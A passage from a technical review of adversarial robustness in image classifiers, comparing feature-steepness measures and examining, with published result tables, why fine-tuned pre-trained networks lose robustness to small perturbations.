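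For instance, suppose the two images have one pixel each, with brightness 0 and 1, and the output jumps from 0 to 1 at brightness 0.5. At a radius of 0.1, the steepness is 0. At a radius of 0.6, the search reaches the jump from either image, and the steepness is about 1 / 0.5 = 2, which is finite because one point of each pair remains at the image. In the stricter version that Croce and colleagues use, both points can approach the jump from opposite sides, so the value at radius 0.6 has no upper limit. Neither value indicates danger if the attacker can change a pixel by only 0.1, so the radius used to measure steepness should match the attack.

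Lassance and colleagues also compared how steepness grows with the radius in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They added random noise to 100 training images, 1,000 times for each radius, and recorded the largest ratios. In a network trained to have a small global Lipschitz constant, the ratio stayed almost level. In an adversarially trained network, it rose at radii of around 0.3, where images of different classes begin to lie within reach of each other. The adversarially trained network had lower error on both clean images (12.8% compared with 20.9%) and images with common corruptions (18.8% compared with 28.5%). Like Hein and Andriushchenko, they therefore prefer local constants to global ones. However, the networks differed in architecture and size, so the comparison was not controlled, and the corruptions were not chosen by an attacker.

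### Correcting for scale and for the head

Several corrections account for scale, but only those that include the head also account for features the head ignores. The table gives four measures for the original map A with an identity head and for the two altered versions. Neither alteration changes any prediction, so an ideal measure of the classifier's robustness would have the same value in all three columns.

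| Measure | Original A | Features × 10, head ÷ 10 | Ignored feature added | What the measurement needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness | 6 | 60 | 106 | Images |
| Steepness after dividing features by their length | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.12 | Images |
| Feature change ÷ distance between unrelated images | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.42 | Images |
| Margin ÷ steepness of the score difference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Images and a trained head |

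Croce and colleagues use the correction in the second row, dividing each feature vector by its Euclidean length before measuring steepness so that only changes in direction count. This brought the steepness of all the robust networks to within the same order of magnitude at every layer, including the two that had looked unusually steep in the middle layers. The correction needs no labels and no head. For a linear head without added constants, the direction of the features fully determines the predicted class. If the head adds constants, a change in length can also affect the prediction, which this measure does not capture.

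Dividing by length also causes a problem when the classifier ignores a feature. The values in the table are for very small perturbations of the image with both pixels at 0.5. For that image, the two original features are 2 and 1, while the added feature is 50 and makes up almost all of the vector's length. Dividing by that length makes changes in the two useful features look tiny, so the measure falls from 1.61 to 0.12, as if the classifier had become far more robust. Raw steepness errs in the opposite direction on the same extractor.

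Another label-free option is to divide the distance an attacker can move an image's features by the distance between the features of unrelated images. A ratio of 1 would mean that a small perturbation can change the features as much as replacing the image with an unrelated one. The example in the table uses a radius of 0.1 and compares images with pixels (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.9). The attacker can move the features of A by 0.6 in the L1 norm, and the features of the two images are 2.4 apart, so the ratio is 0.25. Multiplying all the features by 10 multiplies both distances by 10 and leaves the ratio unchanged.

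The added feature raises this ratio to 4.42 because it responds strongly to an attack on the first pixel but does not help distinguish the two images, whose first pixels are equal. The higher ratio would be a useful warning if the head relied on the feature. Unlike raw steepness, the ratio also depends on which unrelated images the developer picks. If all the photographs in a collection look alike, their features may be close together, and the extractor will seem more fragile than it would on a varied collection.

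One could also measure how much information the features carry about the images, and how much of it an attacker can destroy. Suppose a dataset has four equally likely images, each with different features. The features then carry 2 bits of information, enough to identify the image. If an attacker can alter the images so that two of them have the same features, only 1.5 bits remain. This measure requires no labels or head, and rescaling the features doesn't affect it, since rescaling doesn't change which images share the same features.

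The amount of information in the features is still an imperfect guide to predictions. If the attacker could swap the features of a cat and a dog, the features would still carry 2 bits, but the head would mislabel both animals. If a feature that the head ignores still separated the two images, it would hide any loss of information in the features the head uses. Information is also hard to estimate from a limited number of images when there are hundreds of continuous features.

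The last row of the table includes the head. For the image with both pixels at 0.5, it gives 0.25, the true limit found earlier for this prediction. Multiplying all scores by 10 would raise the margin and the steepness by the same factor, so their ratio would not change. The added feature has no effect because the scores do not depend on it. Both the margin and the steepness must include the head, because dividing the margin by the steepness of the features alone would make the result depend on how the scale is split between features and head.

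von Berg and colleagues use a version of this ratio for whole classifiers. They divide the average margin by a global Lipschitz constant of the scores and call the result normalised co-stability. It can never exceed the average distance from an image to the nearest point with a different prediction, which they call class stability. They estimated both on fully connected networks with eight hidden layers, trained to at least 99% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. Both quantities increased with the width of the network and followed the same general trend as test accuracy, whereas standard norms of the weights did not. This is encouraging, but it is a trend across a few widths of one kind of network, with test accuracy of only about 50%.

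The sudden jump is also a problem again with the global constant. In the example with two one-pixel images, the constant is infinite, so the ratio is zero even though both images are 0.5 away from the jump. A local constant avoids this if its region does not reach the jump.

Training the head requires labels, but computing the margin afterwards does not, because the margin is the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up. For the animal shelter, the developer would have to label photographs and fit a new head to each candidate network. To compare networks before doing so, the developer can use only raw steepness or the label-free corrections, none of which can show which features the head will use.

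## Why pre-trained features can be steep on new data

Zhang and colleagues found that networks that started from ImageNet weights were usually more accurate on clean images than networks trained from scratch, but easier to fool. They attribute this to brittle features that the networks inherit from ImageNet, and argue that these features make the feature space steeper.

### Three models for each dataset

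Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-18 and seven target datasets: Pets, NICO (objects in varied settings), Flowers, Cars, Food, CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, which they made themselves. For each dataset, they trained one network from scratch, one by linear probing and one by full fine-tuning. They tried several combinations of optimiser and learning rate and reported the best accuracy. They then attacked each model with ten steps of PGD at a reported radius of 0.5.

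In the table, the first figure in each cell is clean accuracy and the second is robust accuracy, both in per cent.

| Target dataset | From scratch | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62 / 40.23 | 86.45 / 3.38 | 89.78 / 15.70 |
| NICO | 81.29 / 53.45 | 91.03 / 10.34 | 94.27 / 28.33 |
| Flowers | 61.29 / 55.96 | 87.98 / 8.23 | 91.98 / 27.86 |
| Cars | 74.54 / 53.61 | 41.90 / 0.12 | 81.25 / 18.57 |
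| Food | 74.52 / 28.24 | 58.59 / 0.74 | 78.93 / 22.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.44 / 57.33 | 78.48 / 0.00 | 95.54 / 1.34 |
| Alphabet | 100.00 / 99.92 | 59.60 / 0.00 | 99.94 / 2.90 |

On Pets, which is close to the animal shelter's task, full fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 60.62% to 89.78% but cut robust accuracy from 40.23% to 15.70%, so the decline ratio rose from 33.63% to 82.51%. The fully fine-tuned model was less robust than the from-scratch model on all seven datasets, and the linear probe was even less robust.

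On CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, the models trained from scratch were already so accurate that pre-training could barely improve their accuracy, yet it removed nearly all their robustness. Zhang and colleagues compare pre-training in these cases to data poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model so that it behaves normally on most inputs and fails on particular ones.

### The gap under a stronger attack

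Zhang and colleagues also tested the from-scratch and fully fine-tuned models with AutoAttack and with FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the full radius. The next table gives robust accuracy in per cent at the same stated radius, 0.5.

| Target dataset | From scratch: FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Fine-tuned: FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 38.18 | 40.23 | 5.61 | 26.25 | 15.70 | 1.04 |
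| NICO | 51.88 | 53.45 | 13.06 | 39.02 | 28.33 | 5.57 |
| Flowers | 55.20 | 55.96 | 3.48 | 39.00 | 27.86 | 11.35 |
| Cars | 52.20 | 53.61 | 3.46 | 25.06 | 18.57 | 2.46 |
| Food | 28.86 | 28.24 | 2.45 | 12.19 | 22.30 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.10 | 57.33 | 18.61 | 24.52 | 1.34 | 0.41 |
| Alphabet | 99.87 | 99.92 | 99.69 | 75.83 | 2.90 | 0.00 |

Under AutoAttack, the from-scratch Pets model falls from 40.23% to 5.61%, and its lead over the fine-tuned model shrinks from about 25 percentage points to less than 5. The lead on Cars shrinks from 35 points to 1. On Flowers the order reverses, and the fine-tuned model scores 11.35% against 3.48% for the from-scratch model. The fine-tuned model also scores higher on Food under FGSM at a radius of 2.0, with 4.97% against 4.29%. These two results are exceptions to Zhang and colleagues' statement that the fine-tuned model is less robust by every criterion.

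PGD seems to have worked badly on the from-scratch models in particular. Its ten steps should do at least as much damage as FGSM's single step, but on five of the seven datasets FGSM left the from-scratch model with lower accuracy. Against the fine-tuned models, PGD was the stronger attack on every dataset except Food. The problem is clearest on Flowers, where PGD at a radius of 2.0 left the from-scratch model with 39.31% accuracy, although AutoAttack had already reduced it to 3.48% at a radius of 0.5. If both attacks used the same norm and unit, PGD's larger radius allowed every perturbation that AutoAttack found.

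One possible cause is the vanishing gradient that Croce and Hein described, but the published accuracies cannot confirm it. The step size could also be the cause. The paper gives it as "1.25 (ε/step)", which could mean either 1.25 or 1.25 times the radius divided by the number of steps (0.0625). If it means 1.25, each step in L∞ PGD is larger than the whole allowed range of −0.5 to 0.5. Each step would then move every value with a nonzero gradient to one limit or the other, and the search could never test anything in between.

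The radius of 0.5 also needs a unit. It is plausibly either half a step on the 256-level scale in L∞, or a Euclidean distance of 0.5 for pixels between 0 and 1. It cannot be an L∞ distance for pixels between 0 and 1, because an attacker could then turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the from-scratch Alphabet model would not have kept 99.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. On a 224 × 224 image, the usual input size for ImageNet networks, changing every value by 0.5/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.76, so the two plausible attacks are similar in size. Both are mild. The L∞ radius is an eighth of the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and the Euclidean radius is a sixth of the one at which Salman and colleagues trained their robust ImageNet network.

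A large gap therefore remains only on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet. On the other five datasets, both kinds of model lose most of their accuracy to AutoAttack, which leaves little room for a difference. A smaller attack radius might reveal one.

### Useful but brittle patterns

Zhang and colleagues' explanation uses the idea of non-robust features from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps a classifier on clean data but that a small perturbation can reverse. On this view, adversarial examples exist because networks rely on such patterns, which are real regularities in the data even if people do not notice them.

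For example, suppose each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter in pictures of cats than in pictures of dogs, and each pixel's brightness varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single pixel barely helps to tell cats from dogs, but the sum of all the pixels is on average 100 higher for cats, with a standard deviation of only √10,000 × 0.1 = 10, so it separates the two almost perfectly. However, an attacker who darkens every pixel of a typical cat picture by 0.01 lowers its sum to that of a typical dog picture.

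Now suppose another 100 pixels are each 0.5 brighter in cats, with the same variation. Their sum differs by 50 between cats and dogs and has a standard deviation of 1. This sum also separates the animals almost perfectly, but an attacker would have to darken each of those pixels by 0.5 to turn a typical cat's sum into a typical dog's. The first sum has a steepness of 10,000, and the second has a steepness of 100. A network that relies on many faint differences can therefore be both accurate and very steep.

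The 2019 paper tested the idea by slightly perturbing training images to make a network assign each one to another class, then relabelling the images with that class. Only the images' non-robust features match the new labels as they would in ordinary images, so the labels look wrong to a person. Networks trained on the relabelled images could still classify unaltered test images. The better an architecture did on this test, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network fooled ordinary classifiers with that architecture. The paper argues that this happens because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features.

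*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how general non-robust features are. It compares learning objectives, including supervised learning, contrastive learning and masked image modelling, in which a network fills in hidden parts of a picture. Non-robust features useful under one objective were not useful under another, and adversarial examples transferred poorly between objectives. If these results hold, a network's non-robust features depend on how it learned as well as on its data. A fine-tuned network could still inherit them, because it starts from a particular pre-trained network's weights.

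### Evidence for inheritance

Zhang and colleagues looked for non-robust features with universal adversarial perturbations, which are fixed patterns that each fool a network on most images. They trained a generator network to produce patterns that push almost any image towards a chosen class. The attacked network also assigns the pattern alone to that class. For example, the fine-tuned Alphabet model classified its pattern for "A" as the letter A with 100% confidence.

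On Alphabet, the from-scratch model's patterns contain visible parts of the target letter, while the fine-tuned model's patterns look like noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model relies on non-robust features. This agrees with the AutoAttack results on Alphabet, where the from-scratch model kept almost all its accuracy and the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to zero.

They next applied each finished model's universal patterns to earlier versions of the same model, saved during training. The patterns for the fine-tuned model already worked at the start of fine-tuning, before the network could have learned much from the letters. The weakness these patterns exploit therefore probably came from the ImageNet weights.

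The most direct test used patterns made for the ImageNet network. On the other target datasets, these patterns greatly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned models but hardly affected the from-scratch models. Fine-tuning therefore leaves some of the original network's weaknesses in place. The test can't establish whether the fine-tuned models have more weaknesses overall, because the from-scratch models may have different weaknesses that patterns made for another network don't exploit.

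Their similarity measurements support the same conclusion but add less evidence. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the combinations of features in two networks that correlate most strongly across the same images. It then repeats the search for further combinations and averages the correlations. On most of the datasets, the fine-tuned network was more similar to the ImageNet network than to the from-scratch one. The fine-tuned and from-scratch networks resembled each other more in the early layers, which detect edges and simple textures, than across all layers.

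A network will probably resemble its starting point, particularly after training with small learning rates, and CCA does not distinguish robust from non-robust features. Unlike steepness, it also ignores feature scale, so two networks can be similar under CCA but differ greatly in steepness.

Later work examines how attackers can exploit shared weights. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) covers 352 models tuned from 21 families of pre-trained networks, with four fine-tuning techniques and four datasets. It introduces "backbone attacks", which compute perturbations from the public feature extractor alone, and concludes that models built on such extractors are vulnerable. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes a similar attacker, whose perturbations work on many downstream tasks and still work after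 fine-tuning.

According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), most large vision-language models use CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, as their image encoder. It would therefore matter a great deal if these models inherited CLIP's vulnerability to small perturbations. Researchers already fine-tune CLIP with adversarial training to make it more robust. Showing that the vulnerability is inherited would still require comparing models built on CLIP with similar models that do not start from its weights.

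### Distance, network size and task difficulty

Zhang and colleagues also asked when inheritance does the most harm. They passed images from ImageNet and from each target dataset through the pre-trained extractor and measured how far apart the two sets of features were. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the largest difference between the two sets in the average value of any function from a restricted family. If the family contained only linear functions of limited slope, MMD would be the distance between the two average feature vectors.

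The decline ratio of the fine-tuned models tended to rise with MMD and was close to 100% where MMD exceeded 1.0. This trend depends heavily on two datasets, CIFAR-10 (tiny images), at 98.59%, and Alphabet (synthetic letters), at 97.10%. The other five have ratios between 69.71% and 82.51%. Pets has the highest of these, although ImageNet contains many breeds of dog.

These ratios also come from the weak PGD attack. Under AutoAttack, the fine-tuned models' decline ratios range from 87.7% on Flowers to 100% on Alphabet, and the ratio on Food is 99.7%, slightly higher than on CIFAR-10. That leaves much less variation for distance to explain.

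The remaining factors are the size of the pre-trained network and the difficulty of the source task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network can use both robust and non-robust features, and relies more on non-robust ones when it is too small or its task is too hard. In their experiments, smaller pre-trained networks and harder source tasks generally led to less robust fine-tuned models. ImageNet, with its thousand classes, is a hard task for a network as small as ResNet-18.

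Steepness could have helped test this explanation, but raw values are hard to compare across networks of different sizes. ResNet-50, for instance, produces 2,048 features, four times as many as ResNet-18.

### Two steepness values

Zhang and colleagues report steepness values only for the letter images, where steepness is 367.4 for the ImageNet features and 32.9 for the features trained on letters. They take the gap as evidence that transferred non-robust features steepen the feature space, and they base their remedy, a penalty on steepness, on that claim.

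The steepness values agree with the robust accuracies. A linear probe on ImageNet features had no robust accuracy on Alphabet, while the from-scratch model withstood nearly every attack. However, two values from one dataset can't establish a correlation, and any other difference between the two networks could explain the accuracies equally well. One possible explanation is a difference in margins. The linear probe classified only 59.60% of clean letters correctly, so many of its margins were probably narrow.

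The scale of the features could also account for some of the gap, as in any comparison of raw steepness. The value of 367.4 describes the ImageNet network before fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned Alphabet model, with a robust accuracy of 2.90%, has no published steepness, so we do not know whether fine-tuning flattened its features. The study included three models for each of seven datasets, and measuring the steepness of all 21 would have shown whether steeper models were usually less robust than others on the same dataset.

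### Steep wherever the images are unfamiliar

Features might also be steep on letters because the network wasn't trained on letters. Training constrains a network's response to its training images much more than its response to other images. If so, any extractor could be steep on images unlike its source data, whether or not it had learned non-robust features.

Nern and colleagues used the AS score, which measures how far an attacker can move the features, to test the effect of unfamiliar images. They fed increasingly corrupted copies of the CIFAR-100 images to the network adversarially trained on that dataset, training a new linear head each time. The two corruptions were random noise and zoom blur, which blends several magnified copies of a picture.

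| Images | AS score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-100 | 0.835 | 67.3% | 46.8% |
| Noise, severity 1 | 0.892 | 66.5% | 44.5% |
| Noise, severity 2 | 0.915 | 65.3% | 43.3% |
| Noise, severity 5 | 0.949 | 63.6% | 40.9% |
| Zoom blur, severity 1 | 1.001 | 65.4% | 41.2% |
| Zoom blur, severity 2 | 1.031 | 65.7% | 40.3% |
| Zoom blur, severity 5 | 1.195 | 63.9% | 35.5% |

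The AS score rose and robust accuracy fell with every increase in corruption severity. The network, classes and image size stayed the same, so the corruption alone made the features more sensitive. Poor clean accuracy cannot explain the whole loss of robustness. Clean accuracy was almost equal under the strongest noise and the strongest blur, but robust accuracy was more than five points lower with blur, which also had the higher AS score.

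The increases are at most 43%, far smaller than the elevenfold gap on letters, but a blurred photograph is also much closer to the original than a letter is to an ImageNet picture. The AS score can rise far more with larger shifts. The adversarially trained ImageNet network of Nern and colleagues scored 1.27 on ImageNet and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, about 42 times as much. Adversarial training discourages non-robust features, so this network should have had relatively few to transfer.

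Part of that increase may come from enlarging small images to fit the network. Nern and colleagues tested this by enlarging CIFAR-10 images to three sizes for the same ImageNet network.

| Enlarged to | AS score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| 128 × 128 | 12.7 | 86% | 57% |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2 | 64% | 48% |

Enlarging the images less lowered the AS score and reduced the decline ratio from 83% to 34% and then 25%, so enlargement explains some of the fragility. Yet at 64 × 64 the score was more than six times as high as on full-size ImageNet images, even though the attacker controlled only a sixteenth as many pixel values. Nern and colleagues conclude that a real shift between the datasets remains. The smallest size may introduce its own shift, since the network was trained on larger images, and clean accuracy dropped by 28 points.

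A network can have a high AS score without any training. In their experiment with simple shapes, Nern and colleagues also measured a network with random weights. Under the L∞ attack, it scored 29.25, higher than the ordinarily trained network's 23.80. Under a Euclidean attack the order reversed, with 1.69 for the random network and 3.15 for the trained one. A random network has not learned any features from data, so steepness alone is not evidence that features were inherited from pre-training.

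However, unfamiliar images do not explain all the fragility of transferred networks, because ordinary networks are easy to fool even on their source data. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* reports this for MoCo v3, a contrastively trained network that was among the more robust in its comparison. Most of the network's weakness was present before transfer. Attacks computed for each image reduced its performance by 54% on ImageNet and by 56% after linear probing on other datasets, while universal perturbations reduced it by 36% and 43%, respectively.

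Both explanations can be true, since a network may bring brittle features from ImageNet and also respond even more sharply to unfamiliar pictures. A few more measurements would help separate the two effects, if they corrected for feature scale and used images of one size. If the ImageNet network were about as steep on ImageNet photographs as on Alphabet letters, unfamiliarity could not be the main cause. If it were much flatter on photographs, and an untrained network were as steep on letters as the ImageNet network, the gap between 367.4 and 32.9 would mostly show that training on letters flattens features near letters.

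## How well steepness predicts robustness after transfer

A developer can measure an extractor before transfer to predict how robust a linear probe will be, or how robust a fully fine-tuned model will be. They can also measure it again after fine-tuning to check the finished model. The most direct evidence on all three uses comes from Nern and colleagues, who measured the AS score instead of steepness. They used the same two adversarially trained networks and three target datasets as in their tests of the theorems.

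### Predicting a linear probe

Linear probing leaves the extractor unchanged, so a score measured before transfer still holds afterwards. Nern and colleagues suggest comparing the AS score on the target images with the score on the source dataset. They expect robustness to carry over to the probe if both scores are similarly low, and to be lost if the target score is much higher.

In the table, the relative increase is the rise in average loss under attack, divided by the clean loss.

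| Source dataset | Images tested | AS score | Relative increase | Clean loss | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 2.71 | 3.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 1.08 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 1.27 | 0.19 | 1.38 | 1.64 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 0.22 | 4.36 |
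| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 26.1 | 0.36 | 9.76 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The rule works well for the ImageNet network. Its score on Intel Image is about twice its score on ImageNet, and the Intel Image probe kept most of its accuracy under attack. Its scores on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST are 12 and 42 times its ImageNet score, and the probes for those datasets lost most or all of their accuracy.

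For the CIFAR-100 network, the scores differ much less and give the wrong order. CIFAR-10 has the lowest score, 0.98, but also the lowest robust accuracy, 42.2%. Fashion-MNIST has a score of 2.11 and a robust accuracy of 56.2%. This is partly because the CIFAR-10 probe was less accurate on clean images. But its decline ratio was also higher, at 40% against 33%, so clean accuracy does not explain the whole reversal. The probes may also have had different margins.

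The results here also depend on the robustness measure. By relative increase in loss, the CIFAR-100 network is least robust on Fashion-MNIST of the three targets, as expected from the AS score. But this measure depends heavily on the head. When Nern and colleagues trained a new head on the same network's CIFAR-100 features for their corruption tests, the relative increase on uncorrupted images was 0.64, three times the value in the table.

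Those corruption tests are a cleaner check on the AS score because only the images changed. Across the original images and the six corrupted versions, the score correctly ranks 20 of the 21 pairs by robust accuracy, and the remaining pair differs by only 0.3 percentage points. Small differences in the score can therefore indicate differences in robustness when little else changes, but they did not do so across the three target datasets.

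A developer could also judge a network by its robustness on the source dataset, as *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* recommends for linear probes. This method needs no target images, but it gives only one value per network, and the ImageNet network of Nern and colleagues produced both a probe with 85.3% robust accuracy and one with 0%. Robustness on ImageNet may help the shelter's developer choose between networks, but the developer needs a score measured on pet photographs to see whether the chosen network suits those images.

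### Predicting a fully fine-tuned model

Nern and colleagues also applied full fine-tuning to both networks, and a combined method that trains the head first and then the whole network. All training used clean images. Each cell of the table gives the AS score after transfer, followed by robust accuracy. The AS scores in the linear-probe column are also the scores before transfer.

| Source → target | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Head first, then all weights |
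|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.98 / 42.2% | 8.93 / 3.9% | 6.44 / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 / 56.2% | 6.68 / 40% | 4.27 / 36% |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image | 1.05 / 56.8% | 6.86 / 7.5% | 3.02 / 27.1% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 15.7 / 15.8% | 12.6 / 38.4% | 9.8 / 44.5% |
| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 / 0% | 9.0 / 63.5% | 5.1 / 73.9% |
| ImageNet → Intel Image | 2.7 / 85.3% | 3.8 / 85.8% | 3.9 / 85.9% |

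They found that the score before transfer did not predict robustness after full fine-tuning. For the CIFAR-100 network, robustness rose with the score, the reverse of what one would expect. The targets with scores of 0.98, 1.05 and 2.11 ended with robust accuracies of 3.9%, 7.5% and 40%. For the ImageNet network, the target with the lowest score was the most robust, but Fashion-MNIST, with a score of 53.2, was more robust than CIFAR-10, with a score of 15.7.

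The score loses its predictive value because full fine-tuning changes the features. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-100 network's score from 0.98 to 8.93, and robust accuracy was 3.9%, compared with 42.2% for the probe. On Fashion-MNIST, it lowered the ImageNet network's score from 53.2 to 9.0, and robust accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 0% for the probe. The ImageNet network had responded very strongly to pictures unlike its source data, and training on those pictures evidently reduced that sensitivity. The CIFAR-100 network had little such sensitivity to lose, and ordinary training on clean images does not push features to stay stable under attack.

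The linear map A, with features 3x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂, has a steepness of 6. A linear probe leaves A fixed, so the steepness of its features stays at 6. Full fine-tuning, however, can turn A into any other matrix of the same size, so the initial steepness does not limit the final one.

Some of the rise in the AS score on CIFAR-10 may only reflect a shift in scale from the head to the features. The longest row of the head's weight matrix had a length of 4.4 in the linear probe but 1.31 after full fine-tuning. The AS score alone rises ninefold, but the score multiplied by that length rises less than threefold, from about 4.3 to 11.7. The drop in robust accuracy shows that scale was not the only change.

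Nern and colleagues suggest that a high score before transfer may indicate that full fine-tuning will preserve more robustness than a linear probe. In their results, full fine-tuning was clearly better in the two cases with the highest scores, 15.7 and 53.2. The two methods were almost equal at 2.7, and full fine-tuning was clearly worse in the three cases with scores of 2.11 or less. However, those three cases all used the CIFAR-100 network and a perturbation radius eight times as large as in the others, so the network or the radius may explain the difference instead of the score.

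### Measuring again after fine-tuning

A score measured on the finished model at least describes the features the model uses. Nern and colleagues published these scores but did not test how well they track robust accuracy. The counts below are this report's reading of their published values.

Each source–target pair has three models, one for each transfer method. In three of the six pairs (CIFAR-100 → Intel Image, ImageNet → CIFAR-10 and ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST), a lower AS score always corresponds to higher robust accuracy. Across all six pairs, the score correctly predicts which model is more robust in 13 of 18 two-model comparisons. It is wrong only when the difference in robust accuracy is small. The difference is at most 4 percentage points in the five incorrect comparisons and at least 6 points in the 13 correct ones.

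Three of the five errors come from ImageNet → Intel Image, where the methods differ by only 0.6 points. The linear probe has the lowest AS score there but also slightly lower robust accuracy, because it makes more mistakes on clean images. Its decline ratio is 6.5%, compared with about 8.5% for the other two methods.

The other two errors involve the CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, where training the head first gave both a lower AS score and lower robust accuracy than full fine-tuning. The head may be responsible, because its longest weight row was more than three times as long as after full fine-tuning. Multiplying each AS score by the length of that row, as in Lemma 1, corrects both errors but introduces others, and the product ranks only 12 of the 18 comparisons correctly. Larger weights can widen the margins as well as magnify an attack, so their size alone is a poor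 correction.

When models trained on different target datasets are also compared, each source network has nine models and 36 pairs. The AS score ranks 33 pairs correctly for the ImageNet network and 28 for the CIFAR-100 network. Without the linear probes, it ranks 14 of 15 and 9 of 15 correctly, so much of its success for the CIFAR-100 network comes from separating probes from fine-tuned models. Even when the ranking is correct, models with similar scores can differ greatly in robustness. Full fine-tuning of the CIFAR-100 network gave scores of 6.68 on Fashion-MNIST and 6.86 on Intel Image, but robust accuracies of 40% and 7.5%.

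Steepness does not predict which of two models is more robust when they come from different source networks. The fully fine-tuned ImageNet network has a score of 9.0 and a robust accuracy of 63.5% on Fashion-MNIST, while the CIFAR-100 network has a lower score, 6.86, but a robust accuracy of only 7.5% on Intel Image. The model with the lower score is more robust in 41 of the 81 cross-source comparisons, about as often as guessing would pick the right one. This is unsurprising, because the two sets of models differ in architecture, feature scale and attack radius.

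The comparisons cover only 18 models from two source networks, and they overlap because each model appears in several. Both networks were adversarially pre-trained, unlike most downloaded networks. The results support comparing AS scores between versions of one network on one task, but they provide no threshold below which a fine-tuned model is safe.

### Keeping robust features

Other experiments help explain why the CIFAR-100 network lost so much robustness, although they did not measure steepness. In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2020) took a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and divided it into 17 blocks. They gave the last few blocks new random weights and trained those blocks on clean CIFAR-10 images, then repeated the experiment with more and more blocks. Robust accuracy stayed at about 46% when they retrained only the end of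 the network, but as they retrained more blocks it suddenly dropped to about 2% and eventually reached zero. A new task cannot explain the loss, because the images and classes never changed.

Some robustness also carries over to new tasks when the features are frozen. Shafahi and colleagues trained linear heads for CIFAR-10 on the features of two CIFAR-100 networks. The head on the ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy of 83.05% and no robust accuracy, while the head on the adversarially trained network had 72.05% and 17.70%. Nern and colleagues' corresponding probe had a similar clean accuracy, 70.9%, but a robust accuracy of 42.2% at the same radius. Two adversarially trained networks can therefore differ greatly in robustness after transfer even if they share a source dataset. Comparing their AS scores before transfer would have been a useful test of the measure.

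Shafahi and colleagues also tried heads with hidden layers, which the theorems for linear heads do not cover. On ordinary ImageNet features, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 seemed to rise from 0% with a linear head to 6.61% with five hidden layers. Accuracy fell back to 0% under an attack whose loss function was less prone to vanishing gradients. On robust features, the extra layers did not reduce robustness. In these tests, the robustness came from the extractor, not the head.

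Freezing the extractor limits clean accuracy, so Shafahi and colleagues looked for a way to fine-tune it without losing its robustness. They added a penalty to the training loss,

λ · ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖₂,

where f₀ is the original robust extractor and f is the one in training. A larger λ keeps the features closer to their original values. The table shows the results for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10.

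| λ | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.61% | 89.07% |
| 0.001 | 4.70% | 86.15% |
| 0.0025 | 15.42% | 81.90% |
| 0.005 | 17.61% | 79.35% |
| 0.1 | 18.62% | 73.39% |
| Frozen extractor | 17.70% | 72.05% |

At λ = 0.005, the model was over 7 points more accurate than the linear probe on clean images and almost as robust. The penalty compares the two extractors only on clean images, so it does not directly limit how far an attacker can move the features. Staying close to the robust features on those images was still enough to preserve most of the robustness.

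Freezing the features also works well when there is little data. With only a few CIFAR-100 images per class, a head trained on frozen robust ImageNet features had higher clean and robust accuracy than a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, whether that training started from scratch or from the robust ImageNet network. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave the most robust models.

### The starting weights and the head

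The evidence so far concerns fine-tuning on clean images. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2024) mainly studied adversarial fine-tuning, using two image transformers, ViT and Swin. It compared full fine-tuning, linear probing and four methods that train only a small part of the network or a few added weights.

Robust pre-training mattered even though the fine-tuning was adversarial. Adversarially trained linear probes on ordinary ImageNet weights had less than 5% robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a dataset of 256 object categories. Probes on robust ImageNet weights averaged 42.02% with ViT and 45.89% with Swin, under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. CLIP weights, which were trained on far more data but not adversarially, were no better than ordinary ImageNet weights as a starting point.

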